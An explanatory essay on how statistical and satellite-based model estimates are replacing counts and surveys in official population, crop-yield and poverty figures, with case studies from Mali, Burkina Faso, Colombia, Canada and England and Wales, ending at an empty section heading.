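# When Model Estimates Replace Measurement in Official Data

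## What separates a measurement from a model's estimate?

Official statistics are the figures that governments publish and act on, such as how many people live in a district, how many of them are poor, and how much maize the fields yielded. In France, 300 to 400 administrative rules depend on population (Darin, 2025, *Demographic figures at risk in the digital era*). For example, a pharmacy may open only in a municipality of more than 2,500 people. For most of the past two centuries, such figures came from counts and surveys. A growing share now comes from statistical models, which use other information, often satellite images, to predict the figures for places where nobody has counted.

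### One village, three figures

In an imaginary village of 120 houses, enumerators going door to door get an answer at 114 and list 513 residents, or 4.5 per house. Nobody answers at the other six. The statistical office assumes that those six also average 4.5 residents, adds 27 people and publishes a total of 540.

A sample survey is cheaper than a full count. Enumerators draw 30 of the 120 houses by lot and find 141 people living in them, an average of 4.7 per house. They multiply 4.7 by 120 to get a total of 564 people.

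Nobody visits the village for the last figure. Software identifies 120 buildings in a satellite image. Counts in other villages of the region averaged 4.1 people per building, so the estimate is 120 × 4.1, or 492 people. In *Advances in small area population estimation*, Tatem, Boo and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of multiplication as the simplest way to estimate a population without a census.

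The count and the survey are measurements because somebody got each value by observing the thing itself. The survey team saw only a quarter of the houses, but they were all in this village, and every house had the same chance of being drawn. The 492 is a model estimate, a value that a statistical or machine-learning model predicts from other information. The number of buildings is its covariate, an input the model uses to make the prediction. The counts in the other villages are its ground truth, the measured values used to train or check a model. Despite the name, ground truth has errors too. The door-to-door count also contains a small model estimate, because the 27 people counted for the six houses where nobody answered are an imputation, an estimated value that fills in for a missing one.

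### From counted places to uncounted ones

In practice, the satellite method has more parts. Boo, Darin and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling public health data gaps through Bayesian high-resolution population estimation*, applied it to Kasaï-Oriental, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the last national census was in 1984. Their model is supervised, meaning they fitted it to examples for which they already had the answer.

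The answers came from a "microcensus", a full count of a few small areas. In March and April 2021, field teams counted every building and resident in 213 clusters of about 80 buildings each. When a household refused, the average household size in its cluster replaced the missing number, as in the imaginary village.

The researchers then assembled 292 digital maps of the region as possible covariates and kept five: the number of buildings from satellite-derived data, distance to main roads, plant growth, distance to violence against civilians, and the slope of the ground. These five correlated with the measured values and did not noticeably duplicate one another.

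The model then treats the population of a cluster as the number of buildings times the number of people per building, and predicts each factor separately. For people per building the core is a linear equation:

log(people per building) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄ + random variation

The x's are the four covariates other than building count. The β's are their weights, and α is a starting level that differs between urban, peri-urban and rural places. Training the model means finding the α's and β's that make the observed counts most plausible. In Kasaï-Oriental, most of the model's predictive power came from the type of settlement, and the four covariates added little.

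To test the model, the researchers fitted it on 80 percent of the clusters and predicted the counts in the other 20 percent. This can reveal whether a model reproduces its training data only by fitting quirks in that data. The results for the held-out clusters resembled those for the clusters used in fitting. The researchers then applied the model to all 81,446 settled squares, each about one hectare, and added up the results to get an estimate of 4.1 million people. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95 percent probability that the true population is between 3.4 and 4.8 million.

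How good is that? One common yardstick is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

R² is 0 for a model that gives every place the average and 1 for a perfect model. Boo and colleagues report 0.52. They compute it as a squared correlation, a common variant that would still be 1 if a model estimated every village at exactly twice its true population.

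That blind spot matters because errors can be random or biased. Random errors scatter around the truth in both directions, while bias pushes all results the same way. In Kasaï-Oriental, the model overestimated by about 2 people per cluster on average but typically missed by 99, in clusters that mostly held between 100 and 600 people. If the misses are independent, with the spread of 133 people that the researchers found, they largely cancel over 100 clusters and leave an error of about 1,330, or 13 per cluster. A bias of 30 people per cluster would add up to 3,000, and averaging over more clusters would never reduce it. Because random errors largely cancel, the provincial total is much more certain than the estimates for small areas, one of which was 10,949 people with a range from 5,026 to 21,289.

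The low bias is less reassuring than it looks. Fitting a model pulls its average error towards zero on the training data, and the held-out clusters came from the same survey, conducted in the same two months with the same rule for refusals. If the field teams systematically missed lodgers, the model's estimates would omit them too, and the test would still show low bias.

### Measurements need models too

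Measurements depend on assumptions, as estimates do, and philosophers of science have spent two decades making this case. The philosopher Eran Tal, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Measurement in Science*, distinguishes what an instrument shows from what a person concludes from it. Getting from a mark on a measuring rod to the claim that a table is two metres long takes a model of the measuring process, which may include a correction for the rod's expansion in warm weather. Calibration, the comparison of an instrument with a trusted standard, requires further assumptions about both.

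Population figures work the same way. Many surveys deliberately visit some places more often than others, so statisticians weight each respondent by the inverse of their chance of selection. Someone with a one-in-500 chance stands for 500 people. Without the weights, a survey that favours populous places will overstate how densely people live. Statisticians also have to adjust for non-response. *Census Transformation and the Future of Population Statistics* (Brown and Chipperfield, 2025) describes census offices that use electricity data to guess whether a dwelling that didn't respond is empty or occupied. If they guess that it is occupied, they add imputed people to the official count.

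Wendy Parker, a philosopher of science, examines what separates measurements from model estimates in weather data in *Reanalyses and Observations* (2016). A reanalysis reconstructs past weather on a complete grid by combining the available observations with a weather model's forecasts, so it supplies values for places that had no instrument. Parker tests several supposed differences between reanalyses and ordinary observations and finds that most are smaller than they first appear. Reanalyses involve inference, but so do rain gauge readings, which need correcting for the rain that wind carries past the gauge. Reanalyses also rely on forecasts, but a forecast can be accurate. The difference she takes most seriously is a practical one, which is that people usually understand the errors of a thermometer far better than those of a reanalysis. A manufacturer can check a thermometer against a standard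 and state that it is accurate to within, for example, 0.15 °C. No such standard exists for a whole atmosphere, and many reanalyses come with no error range.

Parker's criterion is useful, but it does not cleanly separate measurements from estimates. The Kasaï-Oriental figures have explicit error ranges, which some censuses lack.

### What a measurement registers

Her argument doesn't remove another kind of difference, which is how each method responds when people move. Suppose the harvest fails and half the imaginary village leaves for the city, whole households at a time. A new count gives about 270. A new survey also gives about 270, because about half the sampled houses are empty. The satellite estimate stays at 492 because the buildings are still there, and it rises to 496 if someone then builds a grain store.

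A measurement is y + e, the true value plus an error, while an estimate is f(x), a function of the covariates. If y changes and x does not, only the measurement changes. According to *Measurement in Science*, realist philosophers make a similar point about instruments. They argue that an ammeter is reliable because its needle would have pointed elsewhere had the current been different. With some model-based values, no signal passes from the object to the instrument. Tal leaves open whether to call such values measurements, but the word matters less than knowing which changes would affect the figure.

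A thermometer also relies on a covariate, the height of a column of liquid. Some philosophers even count some economists' models as measuring instruments, provided that the relation between input and output holds steady and someone can check it against known facts. But physics ties the liquid's height closely to temperature in nearly all conditions, while buildings follow population loosely, with a lag of years, and least reliably during war, flood or famine. Tatem and colleagues acknowledge that models of this type generally miss displaced and nomadic people, and that the areas hardest to count tend to be those where the population changes fastest.

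The difference is also one of degree. A census that imputes a tenth of its households cannot detect changes in that tenth, and a measurement registers change only when somebody takes it. Congo's 1984 census contains nothing about the four decades since, and projections of the national population have ranged from 73.7 to 103.5 million. A model with recent building data may well come closer to the truth, but it can also miss changes. The Kasaï-Oriental estimate is for 2024 and uses head counts from 2021, so it omits any change in household size between those years unless the covariates happened to track it.

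### From political arithmetic to small-area estimation

Scholars were estimating populations before governments published counts of them. European rulers often kept their counts secret, so seventeenth-century scholars had to estimate populations instead, a practice they called political arithmetic. In London, John Graunt worked from records of deaths, which makes burials an early covariate.

Complete enumeration for public purposes came later. Darin dates its start to 1703, when Denmark sent officials to count every inhabitant of Iceland during a severe cold spell. Sweden followed in 1748, and the United States tied its 1790 census to political representation. A complete count became the standard for a legitimate figure. The body that became Britain's Royal Statistical Society took a motto meaning "for others to thresh out". Its founders meant that they gathered facts and left others to interpret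 them.

Advocates of sampling had to overcome that attitude, and their decisive argument was against trusting covariates. In the 1920s the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani kept the records of 29 of Italy's 214 districts as a representative sample of the 1921 census. They picked districts whose averages together matched the nation's on seven characteristics, but the sample turned out to be badly off on others. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman, a Polish statistician, used this failure to argue for random selection instead. When a sample is drawn at random with known probabilities, statisticians can work out the likely size of the sampling error from how it was drawn, without assuming that places alike on seven characteristics are also alike on others.

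Random samples have a weakness that money alone cures. A survey that is excellent for a country may contain four respondents in a given district. Small-area estimation, which combines a survey with other data, grew up to deal with this. In a classic version, which Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published in 1979 for incomes in small American localities, the figure for each place is a weighted average:

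estimate = γ × (survey result) + (1 − γ) × (model prediction)

The weight γ is close to 1 where the survey result is precise and falls as it gets noisier. With no respondents, γ is 0 and the estimate is only the model's prediction. For population maps made without a census, γ is usually at or near 0. *Spatially disaggregated population estimates* (Wardrop, Jochem and colleagues, 2018) describes the general method, which combines full counts in some small areas with covariates available everywhere. *National population mapping from sparse survey data* (Leasure, Jochem and colleagues, 2020) used surveys at 1,141 locations to estimate the population of every 100-metre square in Nigeria. Such maps rely almost entirely on the assumption Neyman had removed, that places with similar covariates are also similar in the quantity being estimated.

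### Three stages of replacement

How much this matters depends on how the statistical system uses the estimate. These uses fall into three stages, though a figure doesn't necessarily move from one to the next.

A model's estimate fills gaps in measurement. When insecurity kept enumerators out of part of Burkina Faso in 2020, Darin modelled the population of the missing areas from satellite images. Enumerators had still counted the rest of the country, and a later census could check the estimates. Tatem and colleagues insist that such methods should complement a census, not replace it.

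Annual population figures in many countries start from the last census, add births, subtract deaths and adjust for migration. The next census then corrects the accumulated error. Without that census, the estimates continue but their errors go uncorrected. Many statistical offices are moving away from direct counting. Two-thirds of European countries planned to use population registers, alone or combined with direct collection, in the 2020 census round, compared with fewer than half in the 2010 round. A good register is itself a record of people, but offices without one have to link tax, health and benefit files and infer from "signs of life" who still lives in the country. According to Brown and Chipperfield, no office had done this well enough by 2025 to fully replace a census. They also warn that people missing from the files may be left out of the figures, or included on the assumption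 that they resemble everyone else.

**An estimate becomes the reference** when people judge other figures, including measurements, by how well they agree with it. This happened some time ago in weather research. Parker notes that scientists routinely call reanalysis data "observations" and use them to evaluate climate models, and that in 2013 one group used a reanalysis to defend the thermometer record of twentieth-century warming against sceptics. That was a fair use because the group had chosen a reanalysis built without the land thermometer readings in question. If it had included them, the group would have been checking the readings partly against themselves.

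## Which official figures already rest on model estimates?

Most of the population figures described here use models because armed conflict kept census staff out of part of the country. The statistical office still had to publish a number for the people living there. Crop and poverty models were mostly adopted because the older surveys, though they still worked, cost too much or came too late.

### Population where enumerators cannot go

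Afghanistan held its last census in 1979. By the 2010s its official population figures were largely projections from that census, according to *Mapping Afghanistan's population* by WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton. From 2011 the statistics office tried to list every household, province by province. TOLOnews, an Afghan broadcaster, reported that the office had completed 12 provinces, but that insecurity had kept it out of some areas within them.

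In 2017 President Ashraf Ghani of Afghanistan asked for better population figures. Ministries needed such figures to divide resources, as WorldPop explains in *A million children vaccinated*. WorldPop and its partners mapped the country's residential compounds from satellite images and combined the map with recent population counts from small areas. The United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA, 2018) showed the result for Kabul province as a grid of 100-metre squares, with a second map of the uncertainty.

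Afghanistan's population remained in dispute after the exercise. KabulNow's *UN Estimates Afghanistan's Population at 48.6 Million* (2026) reports that on the same day in July 2026, the UN mission put the population at 48.6 million and the Taliban-run statistics authority put it at 37.2 million. The gap is nearly a third of the lower figure, and without a census nobody can show which is closer.

Modellers approach such a problem in two ways. A bottom-up model, like the one for Kasaï-Oriental, predicts the population of uncounted places from counted ones. A top-down model takes an existing total, such as a district's, and divides it among small squares. Suppose a district has 10,000 people and two inhabited squares of equal size, one around the market and one on the outskirts. If the model predicts that the first is three times as dense as the second, it assigns 7,500 people to the first and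 2,500 to the second. The estimates always add up to the district total, so any error in that total carries over to the squares.

Burkina Faso used both after its 2019 census. The statistics institute, INSD, used model estimates in its 2022 final report for nine communes that attacks had closed to enumerators and for 28 others that it had counted only in part. The bottom-up model, which Darin, Kuépié and colleagues (2022) published in *The population seen from space*, was trained on census data. According to WorldPop's *Burkina Faso (v1)*, the training data covered 15,817 enumeration areas, the small zones into which a census office divides the country. The main covariate was building footprints, the outlines of buildings that software traces from satellite images. The model used the number of people per square metre of building, rather than per building as in Kasaï-Oriental.

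Many people had fled the uncounted communes, so before training the model, the researchers removed from the counted areas everyone who had come from an uncounted commune. After predicting, they added those people back where enumerators had found them and subtracted them from the estimates for the communes they had left. This corrects for people who fled to places the census reached, but not for those who left the country or moved from one uncounted commune to another.

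WorldPop also tested the model on 141 fully counted communes in the affected regions. The typical error was 9,745 people. The country's communes average about 58,000 people, though Ouagadougou, the capital, pulls that average up. Some errors came from old satellite images. Nearly a fifth of the images dated from before 2016, and WorldPop found towns where newer buildings were missing. Outsiders cannot easily check the building footprints, which came from a Canadian company, Ecopia.AI, because Darin notes that the data are not open.

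A top-down model then spread the official commune totals over 100-metre squares. In the uncounted communes, those totals were themselves estimates from another model.

Distance and armed conflict hindered Colombia's 2018 census in the Amazon, the eastern plains and the Pacific region. Enumerators only partly covered 628 enumeration areas and never visited another 166. Sanchez-Cespedes, Leasure and colleagues (2023), in *Social cartography and satellite-derived building coverage for post-census population estimates*, trained their models on 489 nearby areas with a nearly complete count. They had no footprints of individual buildings, so they used a coarser dataset that gives the total built area in each 90-metre square.

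They also had local knowledge from 90 workshops that the statistics office had held to plan the census. Indigenous and Afro-Colombian representatives at the workshops had mapped their communities and estimated how many dwellings, families and people each contained. With general covariates such as elevation and the density of schools, the model accounted for 54 percent of the variation in population. Adding the satellite data on buildings raised that to 57 percent, adding the community estimates instead raised it to 66 percent, and adding both raised it to 68 percent. The satellite data improved the fit much less than the community estimates did, but it made the population estimates less noisy. Sanchez-Cespedes and colleagues describe their results as post-census estimates to help plan services, so Colombia is a weaker example of an official figure than Burkina Faso.

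Mali gives the clearest account of how much of an official figure comes from a model. *Resultats globaux du RGPH5* (2023), published by the national statistics institute, INSTAT, puts the 2022 population at 22,395,489 and attributes 941,335 of that total, or 4.2 percent, to a model. The model used building footprints, roads and the census's own counts to estimate the population of 1,087 enumeration areas that census staff had not covered. A model had already helped to plan the census. According to WorldPop's *Census-cartography-based gridded population estimates*, the teams who mapped the country beforehand reached 628 of 714 communes, and the model estimated the population of the rest.

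Census offices usually check their work with a post-enumeration survey, a second count in a sample of places. INSTAT found that its enumerators had missed 4.9 percent of people, and it adjusted its figures. For practical reasons, it ran this check only where enumerators had used tablets, which excluded the insecure zones, where they had used paper. INSTAT therefore did not check the counted areas that probably most resemble the modelled ones. It also plans to use this census to build its sampling frame, the list of places from which later surveys draw their samples.

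In all these censuses, enumerators still counted most of the country. South Sudan's last census was in 2008, before independence. WorldPop's *New National Statistics* reports that the South Sudanese government approved nationwide model estimates based on new counts in sample areas and uses them as official statistics. Papua New Guinea's government has adopted similar estimates.

### Canada's crop yields

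Statistics Canada, the national statistical office, used to ask farmers about yields three times a year. In July and September they gave the yield they expected, and in November, with most of the harvest in, they reported the yield they had obtained. Grain handlers and transport companies use the early figures to judge how much crop is coming. A model later replaced the July and September surveys, which collected farmers' forecasts. The November survey comes much closer to a measurement.

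*Crop Yield Modelling Using Remote Sensing, Agroclimatic Data and Statistical Survey Data* (Reichert, Bédard and colleagues, 2016) describes the original model. For each major crop in each agricultural region, software chose up to five of 80 candidate predictors and fitted an equation to past November yields. The candidates came from weather stations, the July survey and a weekly satellite index of plant health, which compares the red and near-infrared light that plants reflect.

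Statistics Canada had meant to launch the model in 2014, but it wasn't accurate enough, according to The Western Producer's *Model-based forecasting debuts* (2015). The statisticians later added farmers' own forecasts from the July survey and kept them because they improved the model.

In 2015 Statistics Canada ran the model alongside the September survey. Reichert and colleagues compared both with the November yields:

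| Crop | Model: difference from November (%) | September survey: difference from November (%) | Closer |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Barley | −11.0 | −8.0 | Survey |
| Canary seed | −16.8 | −21.8 | Model |
| Canola | −17.3 | −18.3 | Model |
| Corn for grain | −4.0 | −8.9 | Model |
| Dry peas | −10.0 | −2.1 | Survey |
| Durum wheat | −10.3 | −10.3 | Equal |
| Flaxseed | −11.9 | −9.3 | Survey |
| Lentils | −17.3 | −10.5 | Survey |
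| Mixed grain | 0.3 | 3.2 | Model |
| Mustard seed | −15.4 | −13.1 | Survey |
| Oats | −7.1 | −7.4 | Model |
| Rye | 0.5 | 2.2 | Model |
| Soybeans | −0.5 | −5.1 | Model |
| Spring wheat | −8.0 | −5.5 | Survey |
| Winter wheat | −3.1 | 0.6 | Survey |

The model and the survey were each more accurate for seven crops, and they tied on one. The average absolute error was 8.9 percent for the model and 8.4 percent for the survey. From 1987 to 2015, neither was consistently closer for any crop, although the model's largest errors were bigger than the survey's.

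Based on this evidence, Statistics Canada dropped the September survey in 2016. The change spared more than 9,000 farmers a phone call, and the figures came out three weeks earlier. It also saved about $150,000, according to *The Evolution of the Use of Satellite and Administrative Data* (Nkwimi Tchahou, Mohl and colleagues, 2022).

Grain traders were warier. "Nobody knows quite how to take these numbers," one broker said in the Manitoba Co-operator's *Grain trade still wary of satellite-based StatsCan estimates* (2016). They remembered that the 2015 model had put the canola crop about four million tonnes too low, though the September survey had been slightly less accurate than the model on canola yield. The loose quality rule is a better reason for caution. Statistics Canada withholds an estimate if its calculated uncertainty is too high, but Reichert and colleagues say the limit amounts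 to tolerating a difference of up to 25 percent from the November yield.

Modelled yields also replaced those of the July survey from 2020, according to Statistics Canada's *Model-based principal field crop estimates, August 2025* (2025). This created a problem because the July yield was one of the model's inputs. A newer version does not use it. That version is trained on the yields that farmers report to crop insurers after the harvest for individual parcels of land, together with satellite and weather data. By May 2022 it was in use in Manitoba and Saskatchewan, while other provinces were still using the older model. Nkwimi Tchahou and colleagues do not explain what replaced the July yield in those other provinces. The method Statistics Canada cites for its August 2025 figures combines satellite, weather and insurance data.

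The insurance records also have gaps. The model cannot locate each crop within a mixed parcel, so it leaves out parcels with no dominant crop. In Manitoba that removes about two-thirds of the parcels and half the sown area. Mixed parcels generally yield less, so the statisticians adjust for the omission. They also assume that uninsured crops do as well as insured ones. The model performed poorly in the severe Prairie drought of 2021, when an early warning would have been especially useful. For British Columbia and the Atlantic provinces, which grow only 2 to 4 percent of the national total, the August figures use the average yield of the previous three years.

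The Canadian system is much safer than Mali's because the November survey still supplies the final yields. The survey results come out about 11 weeks after the model's estimates and provide a check on them every season. The stakes are also lower in Canada, where a bad August figure can mislead a grain trader for a few months, than in India, where modelled yields now count towards farmers' insurance payouts.

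### Poverty, aid and health

The United States has used a poverty model to distribute money since the 1990s. The federal Title I programme gives school districts about $18 billion a year, largely according to how many children live in poor families. Those counts used to come from the census, which took place every ten years and asked about one household in six for its income, so funding in 1996 was still based on incomes from 1989.

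In 1994 Congress decided to switch to more recent Census Bureau estimates if they proved reliable, and it had the National Academy of Sciences review them. The academy's panel did not trust the first set on its own, so for the 1997–98 school year it recommended averaging the new county estimates with the old census figures.

The Bureau's Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates programme uses the kind of weighted average that Fay and Herriot introduced. Its county predictions come from tax returns, food-assistance records and older census data. The Bureau publishes its equations and gives a 90 percent confidence interval for every county. For school districts, which receive the money, it gives only general guidance on how large errors tend to be in districts of different sizes.

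The World Bank uses models to estimate poverty in years without a full consumption survey. Its poverty figures depend on what people consume, and a full survey of consumption is slow and expensive. Analysts use an old survey to work out how consumption relates to simpler facts such as family size, schooling and housing, then apply that relationship to a newer survey that asked only about the simpler facts. David Newhouse and Pallavi Vyas did this for India in *Nowcasting Poverty in India for 2014–15* (2018), when the latest full consumption data were from 2011–12. The Bank used such estimates in the global poverty count by which it judges progress towards ending extreme poverty. The method has the same weakness as the satellite estimate of the imaginary village. If a family starts skipping meals but keeps its house and its schooling, its estimated consumption stays the same.

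In Togo, models helped to decide which individuals got money. In April 2020, the government launched Novissi, a cash programme for people who had lost income in the pandemic. It had no register of poor households, so it first chose recipients by the occupations they had given when they registered to vote. The government and the charity GiveDirectly later expanded the programme into rural areas. For this expansion, researchers used a model to estimate the wealth of small areas from satellite images and identified the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons. Within those cantons, a second model estimated each applicant's poverty from mobile-phone records, such as patterns of calls.

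Emily Aiken, Suzanne Bellue and colleagues evaluated the phone model in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). It wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than the geographic options the government was considering, but would have excluded 9 to 35 percent more than a full social register, which Togo did not have. The model was therefore a good choice for a government that had to act quickly. A full consumption interview was impractical by phone, so for the rural programme the researchers checked the model against a poverty score calculated from household characteristics, which is itself a model estimate.

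Global health figures rely on models wherever countries do not register deaths reliably. For maternal mortality, a group of UN agencies and the World Bank predicts the missing values from national income, fertility and the share of births with a skilled attendant. It publishes an 80 percent uncertainty interval with each estimate. Governments use the figures to track a global target for 2030. In a country with no usable data on deaths, having midwives attend more births will lower the estimate whether or not fewer mothers die.

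### How an estimate loses its label

Each of these offices disclosed its model. INSD explains in its introduction that the population chapter mixes collected and estimated data. But it printed Burkina Faso's total of 20,505,155 under a heading about the population "dénombrée", or counted, and its regional tables do not separate counted people from estimated ones. INSD's leaflet of key figures, *Chiffres clés des résultats définitifs*, gives the same total at the top without qualification.

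When others copy a partly modelled total, they can present it as a full count. The entry *Burkina Faso Population and Housing Census 2019* in GHDx, a catalogue of health data, describes the census as "enumerating a total resident population of 20,487,979". This seems to be the provisional total, which WorldPop describes as a combination of counts and estimates.

Copying does not always have this effect. City Population's *Kompienga* page, which gives the population of one commune, includes a note that some of the country's figures are estimates. The note lists seven communes as fully estimated and 31 as partly estimated, whereas INSD lists nine and 28, so users cannot be sure how much of the country the model covered.

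Statistics Canada labels its model estimates more prominently than anyone else, by putting "model-based" in the title of the release. But it wrote in the 2025 release that "farmers expect to produce 1.0% more barley", although the yields came from a model, not from farmers' answers.

The modelled share of a population figure can also be much higher locally than nationally. INSTAT reports 974,278 residents in Mali's Tombouctou region. A later table, which covers only people whom enumerators counted in ordinary households, has 693,719. The difference is 280,559 people, or 29 percent of the region's population. Some of them may be homeless or live in institutions, but those groups number only 106,567 in all of Mali. Between 18 and 29 percent of Tombouctou's population must therefore come from the model, compared with 4.2 percent nationally, but the regional table does not mark the figure as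 partly modelled.

Error ranges tend to disappear even earlier. For the estimates used to plan Mali's census, WorldPop supplied a full probability distribution for every grid square. In the census results, INSTAT reports the modelled population as a single number, 941,335, and adds it to the counted population, so the total looks exact to the last person. Ranges are also hard to pass on because they can't simply be added together as populations can. Calculating a region's range requires the full distributions for its squares, so a planner who has only the published table cannot do it.

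## How close do the estimates come when there is a measurement to check them?

A model's error range is only as trustworthy as the model. Comparing the estimates with a count of the same places is a better check, but such a count rarely exists, because governments mostly use population models where they can't count people. The strongest tests therefore come from countries that could do a count and didn't need the model.

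### Ten years after a British census

England and Wales hold a census every ten years. In between, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes annual population estimates for 35,672 neighbourhoods, which average about 1,700 residents. Its current method, ratio change, starts from the last census and adjusts each neighbourhood's population in proportion to the change in the number of patients registered with the health service. If a neighbourhood had 1,600 residents and its patient list grew by 2 percent, the new estimate is 1,632. The estimates are very accurate at first, but their errors compound, and by the end of the decade some are too inaccurate to use.

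The UK Statistics Authority's *Geospatial machine learning for intercensal small-area population estimates* (July 2026) describes an ONS test of whether machine learning does better. ONS statisticians trained a model on the 2011 census, gave it covariates for 2021 and compared its estimates with population figures based on the 2021 census. The covariates included patient counts, nearly 300 facts about addresses and buildings, energy use, night-time light and air pollution. The algorithm, XGBoost, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

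The statisticians also tried a much simpler method they call benchmarking, which divides each local authority's population among its neighbourhoods in proportion to that year's patient counts. The last column below shows the errors for a model trained on the 2021 census itself. Errors are percentages of the census-based population, regardless of whether the estimate was too high or too low.

| Error in 2021 | Ratio change | Benchmarking | Model trained on 2011 census | Model trained on 2021 census |
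|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Median error | 3.30% | 3.19% | 3.04% | 2.57% |
| Error exceeded in a quarter of areas | 6.04% | 5.87% | 5.60% | 4.64% |
| Largest error | 259% | 252% | 182% | 143% |
| Areas wrong by 25% or more | 563 | 421 | 664 | 161 |
| Areas wrong by 50% or more | 146 | 75 | 112 | 21 |
| Areas wrong by 100% or more | 23 | 11 | 3 | 2 |

After ten years, the model had a median error of 3.04 percent, lower than that of ratio change. Its estimate was at least twice the true population in three neighbourhoods, compared with 23 for ratio change. But it was wrong by 25 percent or more in 664 neighbourhoods, about 100 more than ratio change, and its median error would be the same if those errors were ten times larger. Benchmarking, which needs no machine learning, had a slightly higher median error than the model but fewer errors above 25 percent and above 50 percent.

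An office could achieve the 2.57 percent in the last column only in a census year, when it already has the counts, so that result doesn't show that the model is ready for use. The model trained in 2011 did worse partly because of model drift, the change in a model's accuracy as the world becomes less like its training data. It also had fewer covariates, and some of the 2011 data were poorer.

Drift changed which places the model got wrong. The ONS could compare 33,647 neighbourhoods in both 2011 and 2021. The model's estimates were off by 10 percent or more in 2,697 of them in 2021, and 1,928 of those had been within 10 percent in 2011. An office that monitored only the problem areas identified in the 2011 census year would have missed about seven in ten of the problem areas in 2021.

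Ratio change is also more accurate than the model for most of the decade. It starts from a count, so it has almost no error at first, while the model has a sizeable error from the beginning. The ONS had results only for 2011 and 2021, so it drew straight lines between them. On that basis, the model probably becomes more accurate than ratio change in the last quarter of the decade.

The model also tended to overestimate density in the emptiest neighbourhoods and became more likely to underestimate it as density rose. This is called shrinkage, where predictions tend to lie closer to the average than the true values do. One cause is that the algorithm cannot predict a density outside the range in its training data. The model had larger errors than ratio change in smaller rural areas, while ratio change did worse in towns. Every method did worst in London, where the model trained in 2011 had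 no advantage over ratio change.

A version that predicted the population of 100-metre squares and then added them up was never off by more than 86 percent in 2021, but it often underestimated crowded places. The two neighbourhoods where it did worst contain the historic colleges of Oxford and Cambridge, where students live at densities found in almost no other square. The ONS suspects that the use of logarithms may also contribute to the underestimates. Suppose two squares have identical input data, but one has 50 residents and the other 200. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 100, while the true average is 125. The ONS had too little data from 2011 to test how this version's accuracy changes over time.

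All these figures come from a favourable test, because the ONS scaled each method's estimates before measuring the errors, so that the neighbourhoods in every local authority added up to the known census-based total. If a model's estimates for an authority of 100,000 people added up to 110,000, the ONS divided each estimate by 1.1. The test therefore measures how well a method distributes a correct total. In ordinary years the total is also an estimate, and the ONS expects more neighbourhoods to have large errors in published figures. A country without a recent census has no known total to scale to.

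The ONS advised against putting the models into production. It wants to test a combination instead, such as applying the model's estimate of each year's change to the last count. This seems sensible, since ratio change is accurate early in the decade and the model makes fewer extreme errors late in it, though the ONS warns that a combination could have the weaknesses of both. As with Statistics Canada's crop model, the results give much stronger support for using the model alongside a measurement than for dropping the older method.

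### A thousand small counts in Colombia

The British model used detailed address records and patient lists, while Burkina Faso and Mali had to rely much more on satellite images. A test in Colombia comes closer to their situation. Darin, Kashyap and Leasure (2025), in *How Accurate Are High Resolution Settlement Maps at Predicting Population Counts*, write that nobody had previously checked this approach against complete and reliable population data in a low- or middle-income country. Governments had already published figures that relied on it.

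Colombia's 2018 census divided the country into 551,028 enumeration areas and recorded how well its staff had covered each one. The researchers kept the 319,837 areas with at least 95 percent coverage. They drew 1,000 of these at random, trained a model on their population counts and predicted the population of all the others. They repeated this with ten samples, three models and six satellite-derived maps of settlements. Unlike the ONS, they did not adjust the predictions to a known total.

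The best combination used Google's building outlines and a Bayesian model from the same family as the one used for Kasaï-Oriental. Its median error was 32 percent for municipalities, with an overall bias of only 1.5 percent. For single enumeration areas, the median error was 148 percent. These areas are so small that a miss of a few dozen people can exceed the whole population, which makes the percentage look worse than the error is. Still, a map of individual enumeration areas shows far more detail than the estimates can support.

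The municipal average also hides large regional differences. The median error was 17 percent in parts of the Caribbean region and 100 percent in the most sparsely settled parts of the Pacific region. Software has trouble finding buildings under forest cover. Google's map showed no buildings in 24 percent of the most remote enumeration areas, compared with 5 percent of the most urban ones, and the researchers treated a blank area as a prediction of zero people.

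The models, which are meant to fill gaps in a census, were less accurate in places that enumerators struggle to reach. Darin and colleagues classed an area as hard to reach if the census had covered, on average, less than 69 percent of people in places of the same type in its municipality. Across models and maps, errors averaged 91 percent in these areas and 56 percent elsewhere. The true errors in hard-to-reach areas may be higher, because the test could include only those that enumerators had counted almost completely.

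Better data from the ground improved the estimates more than a more flexible algorithm did. A random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, did well with detailed maps of buildings. Where maps were coarse or missed buildings, the Bayesian model usually did better because it could also use census staff's counts of buildings in the sampled areas. In the Amazon region, its estimates for municipalities were 17 percent too low, compared with 36 percent for the random forest.

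Larger samples made the results more consistent but only modestly more accurate. Increasing the sample from 500 to 10,000 enumeration areas reduced the average municipal error from 44 to 33 percent and the error for single areas from 224 to 202 percent. Even with the larger sample, the models could not distinguish occupied houses from empty ones, or homes from shops. The researchers suggest adding data on how people use each building.

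An error of 32 percent may be acceptable where no other figure exists, and the researchers call it promising for such places. An estimate with that much error would be a poor basis for dividing a budget between two municipalities of similar size. The result doesn't apply directly to Burkina Faso or Mali, because the models for those countries used far more census counts, as well as commercial building outlines that were not part of this test.

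### Poverty maps against a known answer

Few censuses ask about income, so researchers who test a poverty map usually have no true poverty rates to compare it with. In the World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map*, Corral, Henderson and Segovia got around this in Mexico by treating the households in the very large 2015 Intercensal Survey as if they were the entire country. They therefore knew the exact poverty rate of every municipality in this "pseudo-census".

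They then drew 500 samples from it, each like the sample an ordinary survey might have drawn, and made poverty maps from each. Comparing the maps let them measure random error and bias separately for each municipality.

*Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning* (Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez, 2025) compares gradient boosting, the family of algorithms that includes XGBoost, with the World Bank's traditional poverty maps. The gradient boosting estimates came close to the traditional maps when the covariates were municipal averages from the census, which are much easier to obtain than the household census records the traditional maps require. With only publicly available geographic data, the same algorithm did not produce suitable estimates.

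eTrade for all's *How data integration can improve socioeconomic measurement* describes another Mexican study, in which adding geographic data to a survey made estimates of municipal poverty more accurate and precise than those from the survey alone. A covariate can therefore be useful alongside local measurements but still be too weak to support a poverty map without better inputs.

### How a validation score can mislead

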